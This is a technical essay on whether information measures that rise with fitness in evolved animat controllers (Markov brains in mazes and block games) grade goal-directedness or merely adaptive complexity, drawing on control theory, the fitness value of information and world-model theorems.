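# Do information measures that rise with fitness grade goal-directedness or only adaptive complexity?

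## The question, the animats and the measures

An animat is a simulated agent with a few sensors, a few motors and a small controller that links them. Researchers put animats into a task world, typically a maze or a game of falling blocks, and let the controllers evolve. An animat's fitness is its score at the task, and fitter animats leave more offspring. From about 2011, a loose group of neuroscientists and evolutionary biologists began to compute quantities from information theory on these controllers, generation by generation, to see which changed as the animats adapted. Several of them tend to rise with fitness. One is integrated information, which comes from a theory of consciousness and measures how far a system exceeds the sum of its parts. Others measure how tightly the sensors determine the motors, or how much information the controller's internal state carries about the outside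 world.

A number that climbs as agents get better at reaching something looks like a number for how goal-directed they are. Spelled out, the inference has three steps:

1. Over the course of evolution, the measure rises with fitness.
2. Fitness is success at a goal, such as getting through the maze or catching the right blocks.
3. So the measure grades how goal-directed the agent is.

Step 1 is an empirical claim, and experiments support it for several measures in several tasks. Step 2 is nearly true by definition, but the experimenter sets the goal by writing the scoring rule. Whether the animat itself has that goal, or any goal, is a separate question. The argument depends mostly on step 3. Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour is organised toward an outcome, though accounts differ on whether history, behaviour or inner organisation decides it. A thing can reach an outcome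 reliably without much organisation. A marble released at the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom every time, and few people would call it highly goal-directed.

The rival reading is that the measure grades adaptive complexity, meaning the amount of structure or processing in a system that serves its success in a given niche. A task that needs memory forces any successful controller to do a certain amount of processing. That processing raises both fitness and the measure, so the two correlate even if the measure doesn't track goal-directedness. Within a single task, both readings predict the same correlation, so more data of that kind can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ when something other than success varies. If an experimenter disables one of the animat's sensors and leaves the scoring rule alone, the goal stays the same, but an animat that still succeeds has to make up for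 the missing sensor with memory. On the adaptive-complexity reading, its score on the measure should therefore go up. A defender of the inference could reply that reaching the same end with fewer sensors takes more goal-directedness. That may be right, but showing it requires a test of goal-directedness other than the measure itself.

A measure grades a property if it puts different things in the right order on one scale, as a thermometer does with the temperatures of soup, air and steel. To grade goal-directedness, an information measure would have to order agents correctly within a task, across tasks and across architectures, so that a maze runner with one kind of controller and a block catcher with another get comparable numbers. A correlation within one task, with one kind of controller, is evidence only for correct ordering within that task.

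The people who introduced the measures mostly made weaker claims than the three-step inference. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) proposed them as proxies for "functional complexity", which has no agreed definition, and used fitness to judge which proxies were good. They reasoned that a measure that fails to rise as an organism learns to exploit its environment probably does not reflect complex information processing. They restricted this use of fitness to a single niche, since it makes no sense to ask whether an elephant is fitter than an ant, and conceded that the approach biases the notion of complexity toward useful traits. This matters for step 1, because if a measure must rise with fitness to qualify as a complexity measure, that rise cannot also count as a discovery about goals.

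Other papers referred to goals more explicitly. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, wanted their measure of representation to reflect "functional purpose" and wrote that what a system represents depends on its goals. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, asked directly what it takes for a system to have goals, and distinguished the experimenter's selection rule from anything that belongs to the animat.

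### How a Markov brain works and evolves

Nearly all of these experiments use the same kind of controller, the Markov brain. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) gives the technical description. The brain is a row of nodes, each of which is 0 or 1 in the animat experiments. Sensor nodes take their values from the world, motor nodes control the animat's movement, and the rest are internal or "hidden". Logic gates connect the nodes. Each gate reads a few nodes, looks up their pattern in a table and writes the result to one or more nodes for the next time step. All the gates fire in parallel, and if several write to the same node, it becomes 1 when any of them sends a 1. Then the animat moves, the world supplies new sensor values, and the cycle repeats.

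This arrangement has no memory by default. In the maze animats of Edlund and colleagues, the program clears every node before each update, so a bit survives only if some gate keeps rewriting it, for instance by reading a node and writing the same value back to it. This mechanism has to evolve. Memory improves fitness in their maze because a beacon in each doorway indicates whether the next door lies to the right, and the signal vanishes as soon as the animat steps through.

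A genome, which is a long list of integers from 0 to 255, encodes the gates. A program scans it for a start signal, 42 followed by 213, which marks the beginning of a gene. The next two numbers set how many inputs and outputs the gate has, the ones after that set which nodes it reads and writes, and a further block fills in its table. A gate with three inputs and two outputs needs $2^3 \times 2^2 = 32$ table entries. In general, these entries are probabilities, so a table row of four equal numbers gives each of the four possible outputs a one in four chance. Marstaller and colleagues allowed only deterministic gates, with a single 1 in each row. Edlund and colleagues kept every probability above zero, which makes their animats slightly erratic, and even a controller they wrote by hand for the maze reached only 93% of maximal fitness. A mutation can alter a table entry, rewire a gate, or create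 or destroy a whole gate by making or breaking a start signal. The evolved wiring can be hard to interpret.

Their maze experiment shows how selection works in practice. Each run began with 300 random genomes and lasted 50,000 generations. An animat with six sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes got 300 time steps in a maze, and its raw score was

$$g=\sum_{t=0}^{300}\left(\frac{D-d_t}{D}+L_t\right)$$

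where $d_t$ is its distance from the last door at time $t$, $D$ is the greatest possible distance, and $L_t$ is the number of times it has already passed that door. So it earns a little at every step for being far along, and more for having finished. Ten tries, each divided by the best attainable score and combined by a geometric mean, gave the fitness used for selection. The three best animats went into the next generation unchanged. The rest of the places went to mutated offspring, drawn with probabilities proportional to fitness and with about one mutation per genome. Every 100 generations the experimenters swapped in a new maze, so that the animats could not simply learn one layout.

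High scorers in a generation are often just lucky guessers, so the researchers follow the line of descent instead. They take an animat from the end of the run and trace its ancestors back to the random start. Offspring have only one parent, so the ancestry is a single chain, and all 300 survivors share that chain up to about a thousand generations before the end. The chain records each mutation that led to the final animat. Successive ancestors are too similar to count as independent data, so the 64 runs gave only 64 independent points, each taken at generation 49,000.

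The other standard world is the block game. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and the animat slides along the bottom row to catch some sizes and avoid others. Fitness is the fraction of blocks it handles correctly. In Marstaller and colleagues' version, the animat has four upward-looking sensors with a gap in the middle, so most sensor patterns fit both a small block and a large one. The animat has to combine readings from different moments to tell the sizes apart.

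### Sensorimotor and predictive information

All the measures build on entropy, $H$, which is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other: $I(X:Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$. Researchers estimate the probabilities by running the animat in its world and counting how often each state occurs.

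Sensorimotor information is the mutual information between the sensors now and the motors one step later:

$$I(S_t:R_{t+1})=H(R_{t+1})-H(R_{t+1}\mid S_t)$$

It is high when the animat does many different things and the current sensor pattern settles which. With two binary motors it cannot exceed two bits. An animat that always does the same thing scores zero, and so does one that moves at random. Whether the response is the right one does not enter the formula. Swap the left and right motors of a good block catcher and each sensor pattern determines the response as tightly as before, though the animat may now run away from the blocks it used to catch. (Its actual number could shift somewhat, because different movements bring different sensor patterns.)

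Predictive information applies the same idea to the whole controller, with $X$ standing for all the nodes together:

$$I(X_t:X_{t+1})=H(X_t)-H(X_t\mid X_{t+1})$$

It is high when the controller passes through many different states and each can be reliably inferred from the next. Its maximum for a brain of 12 binary nodes is 12 bits.

The term "predictive information" refers to different quantities in different papers. Edlund and colleagues use it for the first quantity, from sensors to motors, and call the second "total information". Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the maze experiment but called the first quantity sensory-motor mutual information (SMMI) and the second predictive information, which they regarded as the term's original sense. Marstaller and colleagues use Edlund's terms, while Albantakis, Hintze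 and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, use Joshi's. In some block tasks the first quantity falls while the second rises, so "predictive information increased with fitness" can be true under one definition and false under the other. Another variant runs the other way, from motors to the sensors one step later. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, describes that one as how actions change the perceived world, and the sensor-to-motor version as how the perceived world changes the actions.

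### Integrated information in two versions

Integrated information, written Φ, is meant to capture what a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. In the 2011 version the calculation starts by dividing the nodes into $k$ parts, $P^{(1)}$ to $P^{(k)}$, and computing the effective information across that division:

$$EI(P)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}H\!\left(P^{(i)}_t\mid P^{(i)}_{t+1}\right)-H(X_t\mid X_{t+1})$$

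The second term is the uncertainty left about the controller's state at time $t$ for someone who knows its entire state one step later. The sum is the uncertainty left for someone who has to reconstruct each part from that part's next state alone. The difference is the uncertainty added by dividing the network. A bad choice of parts can make almost any network look integrated, so the next step is to search all possible divisions for the one that adds the least uncertainty, called the minimum information partition. For this search, Edlund and colleagues divide $EI$ by $k-1$ times the maximum entropy of the smallest part. Without that correction, the search would almost always select the division that cuts off a single node. Φ is the uncorrected $EI$ across the selected partition.

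A single disconnected node reduces the Φ of the whole network to zero, because cutting it off loses no information. The researchers therefore also compute Φ for subsets of nodes and look for the subset where it is highest. This subset is the main complex, and its Φ is called Φ_MC. In an illustration with seven AND gates, Φ is 0.269 bits for the full network and 1.327 bits for the five gates of its main complex. The search takes a lot of computation, because ten nodes can be partitioned in 115,975 ways and sixteen in about ten billion. This is a large part of why animats have such small brains.

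The later version, Φ^Max, comes from integrated information theory 3.0, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi set out in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). It uses causal tests instead of observed frequencies. Working from the brain's complete transition table, the calculation puts the system into every possible state with equal weight, including states the animat never visits, and works out how each node or group of nodes, in its current state, constrains the system's past and future. A group counts as a "concept" only if cutting it into pieces would lose some of that constraint. To test the system as a whole, the calculation replaces the signals running in one direction between two parts with noise and measures how much the full set of concepts changes. Φ is the change produced by the cut that alters the set least, and Φ^Max is the highest Φ over all subsets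 of nodes. Albantakis describes it roughly as the minimal intrinsic information lost under any partition. The value depends on the brain's state, so Albantakis and colleagues average it over the states an animat goes through during its trials, weighted by how often each occurs.

Because each cut runs in one direction only, feedback becomes essential. If signals flow from part A to part B and never back, cutting the connections from B to A removes nothing, and Φ is zero. A purely feedforward network therefore scores zero under Φ^Max however much it computes, and so does a node that feeds only itself, since a single node has no parts to divide. Φ_MC has no such rule. Three circuits of two nodes each make the contrast plain, assuming that all four joint states occur equally often:

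| Circuit | $I(X_t:X_{t+1})$ | Φ_MC | Φ^Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each node copies itself | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Each node copies the other | 2 bits | 2 bits | above 0 |
| One node takes random input, the other copies it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

In the second circuit, each node's next state gives no information about its own previous state, which leaves one bit of uncertainty per node. Together, the two nodes' next states determine both previous states, so $EI$ is $1+1-0=2$ bits. The first circuit has the same amount of predictive information but no integration. The third is purely feedforward, and the two versions of Φ give conflicting values for it.

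The same disagreement appears in real animats. Edlund and colleagues report that the main complex in their maze runners usually consisted of sensors and motors and occasionally included the memory bit. In the block catchers of Albantakis and colleagues, the sensors receive nothing from the rest of the brain and the motors send nothing back to it, so under Φ^Max neither can belong to a main complex, which can contain at most the four hidden nodes. Because the two measures can apply to entirely different parts of a brain, a correlation between fitness and Φ^Max in one study does not replicate a correlation between fitness and Φ_MC in another.

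### Representation

The last measure brings in the world. Let $E$ be some features of the environment, $S$ the sensors and $M$ the remaining nodes, hidden and motor. Marstaller and colleagues define representation as

$$R=H(E:M\mid S)=H(E\mid S)-H(E\mid M,S)$$

which is the information the internal states carry about the environment beyond what the sensors show at that moment. They condition on the sensors because of cameras. A camera's internal state matches the scene in front of it in enormous detail, yet everything in it comes straight from the lens, and they did not want to call that representation.

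Suppose a block is equally likely to move left or right, and the sensors do not currently show which. Given the sensors alone, there is one bit of uncertainty about its direction. If the brain has worked out the direction by comparing two earlier readings and stored it in a memory node, knowing that node's state as well removes the uncertainty, so $R=1-0=1$ bit. A camera-like brain, whose internal nodes only copy the present sensor values, adds no information to the sensors, so $R=1-1=0$. If the memory node is right only nine times in ten, $R$ drops to about 0.53 bits. If the sensors showed the direction directly, $R$ for it would be zero even with a perfect memory, because there would be no uncertainty left to remove.

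If the motors now follow only the memory node, the animat moves correctly, but its sensorimotor information at that moment is zero because the sensors carry no information about the direction it is acting on. $R$ captures the stored information that the other measure misses. But $R$ would still be one bit if no gate read the memory node, or if the animat used it to dodge the blocks it should catch. As Albantakis points out, $R$ does not capture whether the stored information plays any causal role in behaviour.

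The measure also depends on which features of the world the experimenters choose to list. Marstaller and colleagues reduced the 1,600 possible states of their block world to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the left or right of the animat, whether it is small or large, and which way it is moving. They say the choice reflects what they believed to be salient. A maze would need a different list that included doors and walls, and nothing in the formula makes a bit about doors equivalent to a bit about blocks.

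## What theory says about information and success

None of these measures contains a term for success, so it isn't obvious why evolution should increase them. The basic reason is that an agent can match its actions to its circumstances only if something inside it varies with those circumstances, and information theory can quantify how much variation a given degree of matching requires. Biologists, control engineers and AI researchers have each proved versions of this under quite different assumptions, and most of the theorems establish only the minimum required.

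### What a cue is worth

The tightest link between information and success comes from population biology. In *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) asked how much faster a lineage can grow if its members respond to a cue about the coming season. They had in mind organisms like desert annuals, whose seeds get one chance to reproduce and leave no offspring if they germinate in a drought year.

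The simplest case is a repeated bet on which of two equally likely states of the world will occur. Money on the right state doubles, and money on the wrong one is lost. For a population, the share of money bet on each state corresponds to the share of offspring that develop into the type suited to that state. Without a cue, the best long-run policy is to split the money evenly, which returns exactly what was bet each round, so growth is zero. Betting everything on one state each round has the same average return but eventually loses everything.

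Now add a cue that is right 90% of the time. The best policy puts 90% of the stake on the state the cue indicates and 10% on the other. Nine times in ten the holdings grow by a factor of 1.8, and one time in ten they shrink to a fifth. In doublings per round, that is

$$0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2\approx 0.531$$

The cue's mutual information with the world is the same number. Uncertainty falls from one bit before the cue to $H(0.1)\approx 0.469$ bits after it, a drop of 0.531 bits, where $H(0.1)$ is the entropy of an event with a 10% chance. After ten rounds, the informed bettor has about 40 times as much money as the uninformed one.

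The payoffs don't affect the cue's value here. If the right bet pays 7-for-1 on one state and 3.5-for-1 on the other, growth is faster by the same amount with and without the cue, so the cue's value stays at 0.531. *Information and fitness* (Taylor, Tishby and Bialek, 2007) traces the gambling version of the result to Kelly, who showed in the 1950s that information about the outcome of a game bounds the rate at which winnings accumulate.

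The exact equality requires that the organism can hedge in the right proportions, both with the cue and without it. Often it can't, because being the wrong type for the year isn't deadly enough. In an example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, one type leaves 5 offspring in the kind of year that suits it and the other type leaves 3, while each leaves 1 in the other kind of year. If both kinds of year are equally common, a perfect cue carries 1 bit but adds only about 0.65 bits of growth, because neither type can exploit that certainty as fully as a pure specialist would. They prove that, in general, the growth a cue adds can't exceed the mutual information. If one type does best in every kind of year, even the most accurate cue adds no growth.

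The mutual information ceiling on fitness gain assumes that everyone in a generation sees the same cue. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019) find in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* that when each individual senses the signal for itself, the average fitness gain exceeds the mutual information, because selection favours those that got a better reading by chance.

The equality applies to compound growth over many generations that face shared weather, whereas an animat's score adds up over the steps of a trial. Under additive scoring, a cue's value need not rise with the information it carries. With the same payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a perfect cue adds 1 offspring on average when the two kinds of year are equally likely. When the kind that yields 5 comes only one year in three, the cue adds 1.33 offspring, although it carries less information, about 0.92 bits instead of 1. So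 even in this simple setting, the environment where a cue carries more bits can be the one where it helps less.

### Requisite variety and the control bound

Control theory approaches the matter from the side of keeping things steady. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated his law of requisite variety in 1956. A disturbance $D$ arrives, a regulator picks an action $A$, and together they fix an outcome $O$. Suppose that under any single action, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then a regulator with three actions that faces nine disturbances cannot hold the outcomes to fewer than three. In terms of entropy,

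$$H(O)\ge H(D)-I(D:A)$$

The law holds because the outcome is exactly as uncertain as the disturbance once the action is known, and not knowing the action can only add uncertainty. So the regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes by no more than the information it has about the disturbance. Joshi and colleagues cited this law as their reason to look for a link between sensorimotor information and fitness in the maze.

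Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, dropped Ashby's condition on actions and added a term for what control can do blind:

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X:C)$$

Here $X$ is the initial state of the controlled system and $C$ is the state of the controller. $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the drop in uncertainty about the system when the controller uses its sensor, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the largest drop that any fixed action can achieve without the sensor. Each bit of information from the sensor therefore reduces uncertainty by at most one bit more than the best fixed action does. In the paper's running example, a controller can either leave a single bit alone or flip it. Neither action alone reduces uncertainty, so the open-loop term is zero. With a perfect sensor and a fair bit, the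 controller flips every 1, the final state is always 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor errs 10% of the time, the final state is 0 in 90% of cases and uncertainty falls by 0.531 bits.

The open-loop term matters for the question of goals. The marble in the bowl needs no sensing, because the bowl's shape guides it to the bottom. Similarly, an agent needs fewer bits to reach an end if its world or body already funnels many starting points into that end. The information that control requires therefore depends on how much the agent's world and body already do, as well as on how reliably the agent reaches the end.

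### The minimum information for each level of fitness

Taylor and colleagues turned this reasoning into a curve. Let a function $f(a,s)$ give the fitness of internal state or action $a$ when the environment is in state $s$. Any mechanism that links the two has a certain mean fitness and carries a certain amount of information, so it occupies a point on a plane. Among all the mechanisms that reach mean fitness $F$, one carries the least information:

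$$I_{\min}(F)=\min_{p(a\mid s):\ \langle f\rangle = F} I(S:A)$$

A minimum exists because mean fitness is linear in the response probabilities $p(a\mid s)$, whereas information is a convex function of them. The optimal responses take the form

$$p(a\mid s)\propto p(a)\,e^{\lambda f(a,s)}$$

The organism starts from its habitual mix of responses and shifts it toward fitter ones. At $\lambda=0$ it ignores the environment, and as $\lambda$ grows it comes to give the best response every time. Communication engineers call this construction the rate–distortion function, which gives the fewest bits per symbol needed to transmit a signal within a given error.

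A two-choice game illustrates the curve. If two sensor patterns are equally likely and each has one correct move, an agent that is right a fraction $F$ of the time needs at least $1-H(F)$ bits when $F$ is above one half, and none at one half, because it can guess. Going from 50% to 60% correct takes about 0.03 bits, while going from 90% to 100% takes 0.47. Success therefore rises most per bit when the agent has little information, and *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) reports the same pattern of diminishing returns for self-replicating individuals in a fluctuating environment.

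Taylor and colleagues also computed the curve for a real case, the gene that lets the bacterium *E. coli* digest lactose. Across their range of sugar levels, perfect regulation would raise growth by 1.6%. The cell can get about 1% with almost no information, through a broad spread of expression levels in the population. The last 0.1% requires well over one bit. Real genetic switches are usually estimated to be able to transmit less than two bits, so this requirement may be close to the physical limit.

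This result is hard to apply to the animat experiments because the theorem is about information on the state of the world that decides the payoff, while sensorimotor information is about what the sensors currently show. If the sensors show everything relevant, the minimum applies directly to sensorimotor information. If the animat acts from memory, sensorimotor information can drop below the curve without any loss of fitness. Taylor and colleagues note that the information an organism needs is about the future state of its environment. They also use the term "predictive information" for this, but it is a different quantity from the one computed between successive states of a controller.

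The other complication, which bears on step 3 of the inference from fitness to goal-directedness, is that the minimum information required depends on the task as much as on the success. Taylor and colleagues find that, near perfect performance, each halving of the remaining shortfall requires another half a bit for each variable the organism has to control. A cell that regulates ten genes therefore needs five more bits for an improvement that requires only half a bit in a one-gene cell. Similarly, in a version of the two-choice game with four equally likely patterns and four moves, an agent that is right only 70% of the time needs at least 0.64 bits, which is more than the 0.53 bits needed by an agent that is right 90% of the time with two patterns. A scale based on required bits would therefore rank the less accurate player of the harder game higher. That ranking fits the view that harder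 games call for more goal-directedness, but the theorem doesn't support that view.

### World models

A stronger kind of theorem is meant to show that success requires a model of the world. Such theorems descend from the good regulator theorem, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970 and which is usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the entropy of its environment must follow a deterministic policy. A policy can be deterministic without modelling the environment, for example by taking the same action in every state.

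Their own theorem starts from competence over many goals. The term "world model" has become elastic, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that run from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues mean something definite: an estimate $\hat q$, with bounded error, of the probability $q$ that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Their agent is a function that takes in the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Goals can be sequences ("reach A, then B") or alternatives ("do this or that"), and the depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$ the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its policy alone determines a model with error at most

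$$|\hat q-q|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{q(1-q)}{1-\delta}}$$

For a transition with probability one half and an agent that does 90% as well as the best possible agent, the error bound is 0.105 at depth 51. At depth 2 the bound is 0.745, which is useless because always guessing one half gives an error of at most 0.5.

The proof uses an algorithm that gives the agent either-or goals, each with two mutually exclusive branches, and records which branch the agent pursues. A competent agent pursues the more likely one. In a hypothetical example, one branch is that a stiff door opens at most three times in ten pushes, and the other is that it opens more often. Without access to the agent's internals, the algorithm can estimate roughly how often the door opens by moving the threshold until the agent switches branches.

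The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The environment must be finite with fixed rules, every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see the whole state at each step. Richens and colleagues relaxed the competence condition in an experiment with a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applied, but the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. The error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims the result under weaker assumptions. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) varies the environment instead of the goal. It states that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned a causal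 model of that environment.

Richens and colleagues also prove that depth is essential, because if an agent's goals all concern the very next step, nobody can extract anything about the transition probabilities from its policy, even an optimal one. They add that the main theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, and leaves open whether the agent uses that model for planning or anything else.

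These results do not cover an evolved animat, which has one task, receives no goal as an input and sees only a small patch of its world. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, and the new theorem derives a model from a policy and a goal. Because the theorem requires the goal to be known already, an observer cannot use it to learn what an agent's goals are.

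### Necessary bits and surplus bits

Tkačik and Bialek (2014) state the general position in *Information processing in living systems*: collecting bits cannot be an organism's goal, yet "any real goal requires a minimum number of bits." Adami makes a stronger claim about paired positions in an RNA molecule, writing that when selection maximises fitness, information must be maximised too. The theorems do not support this claim for behaviour. They show that fitness $F$ requires at least $I_{\min}(F)$ of information. An agent with more than the minimum may perform very well or very badly, and the only mathematical limit on the surplus is the entropy of the sensors, motors and nodes.

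*Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007) argues that organisms must spend resources to collect information. If each bit required enough resources, this could cap how much they collect and push them down toward the curve. Animats face no fitness penalty for extra gates, which is consistent with the sharp lower edge and lack of an upper one that Joshi and colleagues saw in their maze runners.

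The theorems also do not cover integrated information (Φ). They all constrain the information that an agent's states or actions carry about the world, and none has a term for how inseparable the parts of the controller are. If Φ rises with fitness, something else must explain it, such as which wiring is easy to evolve with the available gates and nodes.

### Toward the food or away from it

Relabelling is a deeper problem than surplus bits, because it affects even agents with no surplus. Suppose food appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and a sensor shows which. One agent always moves toward the food and another always moves away. In both, the sensor reading determines which of two equally frequent moves the agent makes, so sensor and motor share exactly 1 bit of mutual information. Any one-to-one renaming of the motor states leaves mutual information unchanged. Touchette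 and Lloyd's flipping controller has the same symmetry. With a sensor that is always wrong, it still gathers 1 bit and removes 1 bit of uncertainty, but it reliably produces the opposite state.

A defender of the measure can accept all of this and reply that the fleeing agent also has a goal, staying away from food, which it may pursue just as strongly. On this view, the measure grades how goal-directed an agent is, and identifying its goal is a separate task.

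That answer is good for two moves but looks much weaker with four. Suppose the food lies north, east, south or west of the agent, which can step in any of these directions. There are 24 one-to-one ways to assign steps to readings. One always approaches the food, one always flees it, and two always step to the same side of it. The other 20 are jumbles. For instance, an agent might approach food in the north, flee food in the west and sidestep food in the east and south. All 24 carry 2 bits, the maximum. If the measure grades goal-directedness, every jumble is as goal-directed as an agent can be with four moves. A payoff table can be written to make any behaviour optimal, so writing one for a jumble doesn't show that the jumble is goal-directed. Richens and colleagues make a related complaint about theorems used to infer beliefs and utilities from choices, which may be able to assign a utility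 function even to a policy that acts at random.

### Counting only the relevant bits

The obvious fix is to count only the information that contributes to success. Daniel Polani and colleagues developed such a measure, called relevant information, which is the least information about the world that an agent's actions must carry to reach a given level of reward. It has the same construction as $I_{\min}(F)$, with reward in place of fitness. *The Physics of Life* (2025) takes a similar approach for organisms, treating the fitness value of information as a special kind of semantic information whose value is measured by growth.

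In the two-move case, the repair separates the agents. If approaching food earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the first agent's perfect score requires 1 bit. The fleeing agent scores 0, which is worse than moving at random, so its level of success requires no information. If escape earns the point instead, the fleeing agent's score requires 1 bit and the first agent's requires none, although neither agent has changed. The goal is therefore specified in the payoff table, which is an input to the calculation. For a bacterium, growth is at least a non-arbitrary candidate for the payoff, since selection acts on it whether or not anyone is observing, whereas an animat's payoffs are chosen by the experimenter.

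We also learn little about an individual agent from its relevant information. Once the table and the statistics of the world are fixed, relevant information depends only on the score, so two block catchers that are right 90% of the time get the same value whatever goes on inside them. For agents doing the same task, it is just fitness in different units. Differences between tasks mostly reflect how much information each task requires, as when the four-choice player outranked a two-choice player who was better at its own game.

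Van Dijk (2014), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, extends the analysis to an agent with several goals. The thesis treats the description of the current task as a second source of information, alongside the state of the world, and asks how much of it the agent's actions require. This relevant goal information is closer to what a scale of goal-directedness should measure, because it depends on whether behaviour changes when the goal does. Van Dijk finds that an agent can, up to a point, trade goal information against information about the world without performing worse, and that minimising goal information produces ritualised behaviour. Equally successful agents can therefore use different amounts of goal information. However, the set of goals still comes from outside the agent. An animat that evolves under a single scoring rule has only one goal, so there is no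 uncertainty about the goal and its relevant goal information is zero, however well it performs.

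## Evolution experiments that correlate the measures with fitness

According to the theorems, success requires some minimum of information. They don't establish which controllers evolution will build, or whether animats with more integrated information usually perform better. Edlund and colleagues tested this in their maze, where they could compare several measures on the same animats.

The maze is a series of parallel walls, each with one door at a random position, and the layout doesn't repeat for at least 26 walls. The animat has six sensors: three detect obstacles ahead, two detect walls to the left and right, and one reads the beacon in a doorway. If the animat has lost the beacon's signal by the time it reaches the next wall, it can only guess which way to search for the door.

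For the correlations, the researchers measured fitness again instead of using the score that had driven selection. They sent each animat through ten new random mazes, ten times each, and averaged the results, so that a high score could not come from a lucky trial or a familiar layout. They then took one animat from each of the 64 evolutionary runs, ranked the 64 by fitness and by each measure, and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

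Besides Φ_MC, sensorimotor information and predictive information, they included three measures that take less computation than Φ. Atomic Φ is the effective information when every node is treated as a separate part, which avoids the search for the best partition. Multi-information is the sum of the nodes' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole controller, and it measures how much the nodes depend on each other at one moment. Synergistic information is the controller's predictive information minus the information each node shares with its own next state.

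| Measure | Rank correlation with fitness |
|---|---|
| Φ_MC | 0.937 |
| Atomic Φ | 0.784 |
| Multi-information | 0.776 |
| Sensorimotor information | 0.63 |
| Synergistic information | 0.553 |
| Predictive information | 0.335 |

All six correlations are statistically significant. With smoothly distributed data, a correlation of 0.937 would mean that the fitter of two randomly chosen animats scores higher on the measure about 89% of the time. For a correlation of 0.335, it would be about 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

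Edlund and colleagues suggest that measures of integration correlate best with fitness here because the task requires memory, which sensorimotor information does not capture. But they also found cases where sensorimotor information correlated very well with fitness even though the animat used memory, and they could not explain the difference.

Some of the correlation between Φ_MC and fitness may also arise because success affects the measure. Φ_MC depends on observed states, and the main complex usually consisted of sensors and motors. The motors move the animat, which changes what its sensors detect next. An animat that moves steadily from door to door therefore receives different sensor patterns from one that keeps bumping along a wall, and its Φ_MC can differ for that reason alone.

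### How much one bit of memory explains

The fittest animat reached 88% of the maximum score, close to the hand-written controller's 93%. To find out which nodes it relied on, the researchers fixed each node in turn at 0 or 1 and checked whether fitness fell. Only one of the four hidden nodes affected fitness, although the other three were also connected to the rest of the network. Only nine of the brain's 17 gates were useful, and those nine included two pairs of duplicates.

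The useful hidden node stores the beacon's signal. In a doorway, it becomes 0 if the next door is to the right and 1 otherwise. It keeps that value until the animat reaches the next wall, where the animat goes right on 0 and left on 1. One motor node feeds back to itself, which keeps the animat moving in the same direction and provides a little extra memory. If a side sensor detects a wall, the animat turns back, and once a door is in front of it, it steps through.

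This circuit appeared around generation 15,000 of its run, and all the plotted measures changed markedly at that point. They stopped rising when fitness levelled off. Across the 64 runs, the same innovation divided the animats into two groups. Animats that couldn't use the beacon stayed below about 60% of maximal fitness, and those that could scored above 70%, except one that used the signal but didn't exceed 60%.

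Such a split can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose half of the 64 runs evolved the memory bit, and every animat with it had higher fitness and higher Φ_MC than every animat without it. Even if fitness and Φ_MC were unrelated within each half, the rank correlation over all 64 runs would average about 0.75, which is the most a two-way split can contribute. If only a quarter of the runs had evolved memory, it would average about 0.56.

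The correlation of 0.937 for Φ_MC is well above this limit, so Φ_MC must also correlate with fitness within the groups. If the groups are the same size, the correlation within each would have to be about 0.75. One plausible source of this correlation is the slight randomness of the gates. A lineage that evolves more reliable gates will tend both to make fewer wrong turns and to have node states that constrain each other more tightly. For sensorimotor information, however, the split alone could account for the whole correlation of 0.63.

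Both groups evolved under the same scoring rule, and the main difference between them is whether the animat can remember one bit from a doorway until it reaches the next wall. The correlation would be the same whether we described the animats with memory as more goal-directed or as equally goal-directed but better informed.

### The floor in the maze data

Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 126 new runs of 60,000 generations. The correlation between Φ_MC and fitness, calculated as before with one animat per run, was 0.79. This is still strong, but the drop from 0.937 is larger than expected from chance alone with samples of this size.

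They also computed a separate correlation for each run, using ancestors sampled every thousand generations along the line of descent. These 126 coefficients had a mean of 0.69 and a variance of 0.24. If all the coefficients were between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.69 would limit the variance to 0.214. So, if the reported variance is correct, fitness and Φ_MC were negatively correlated in some runs.

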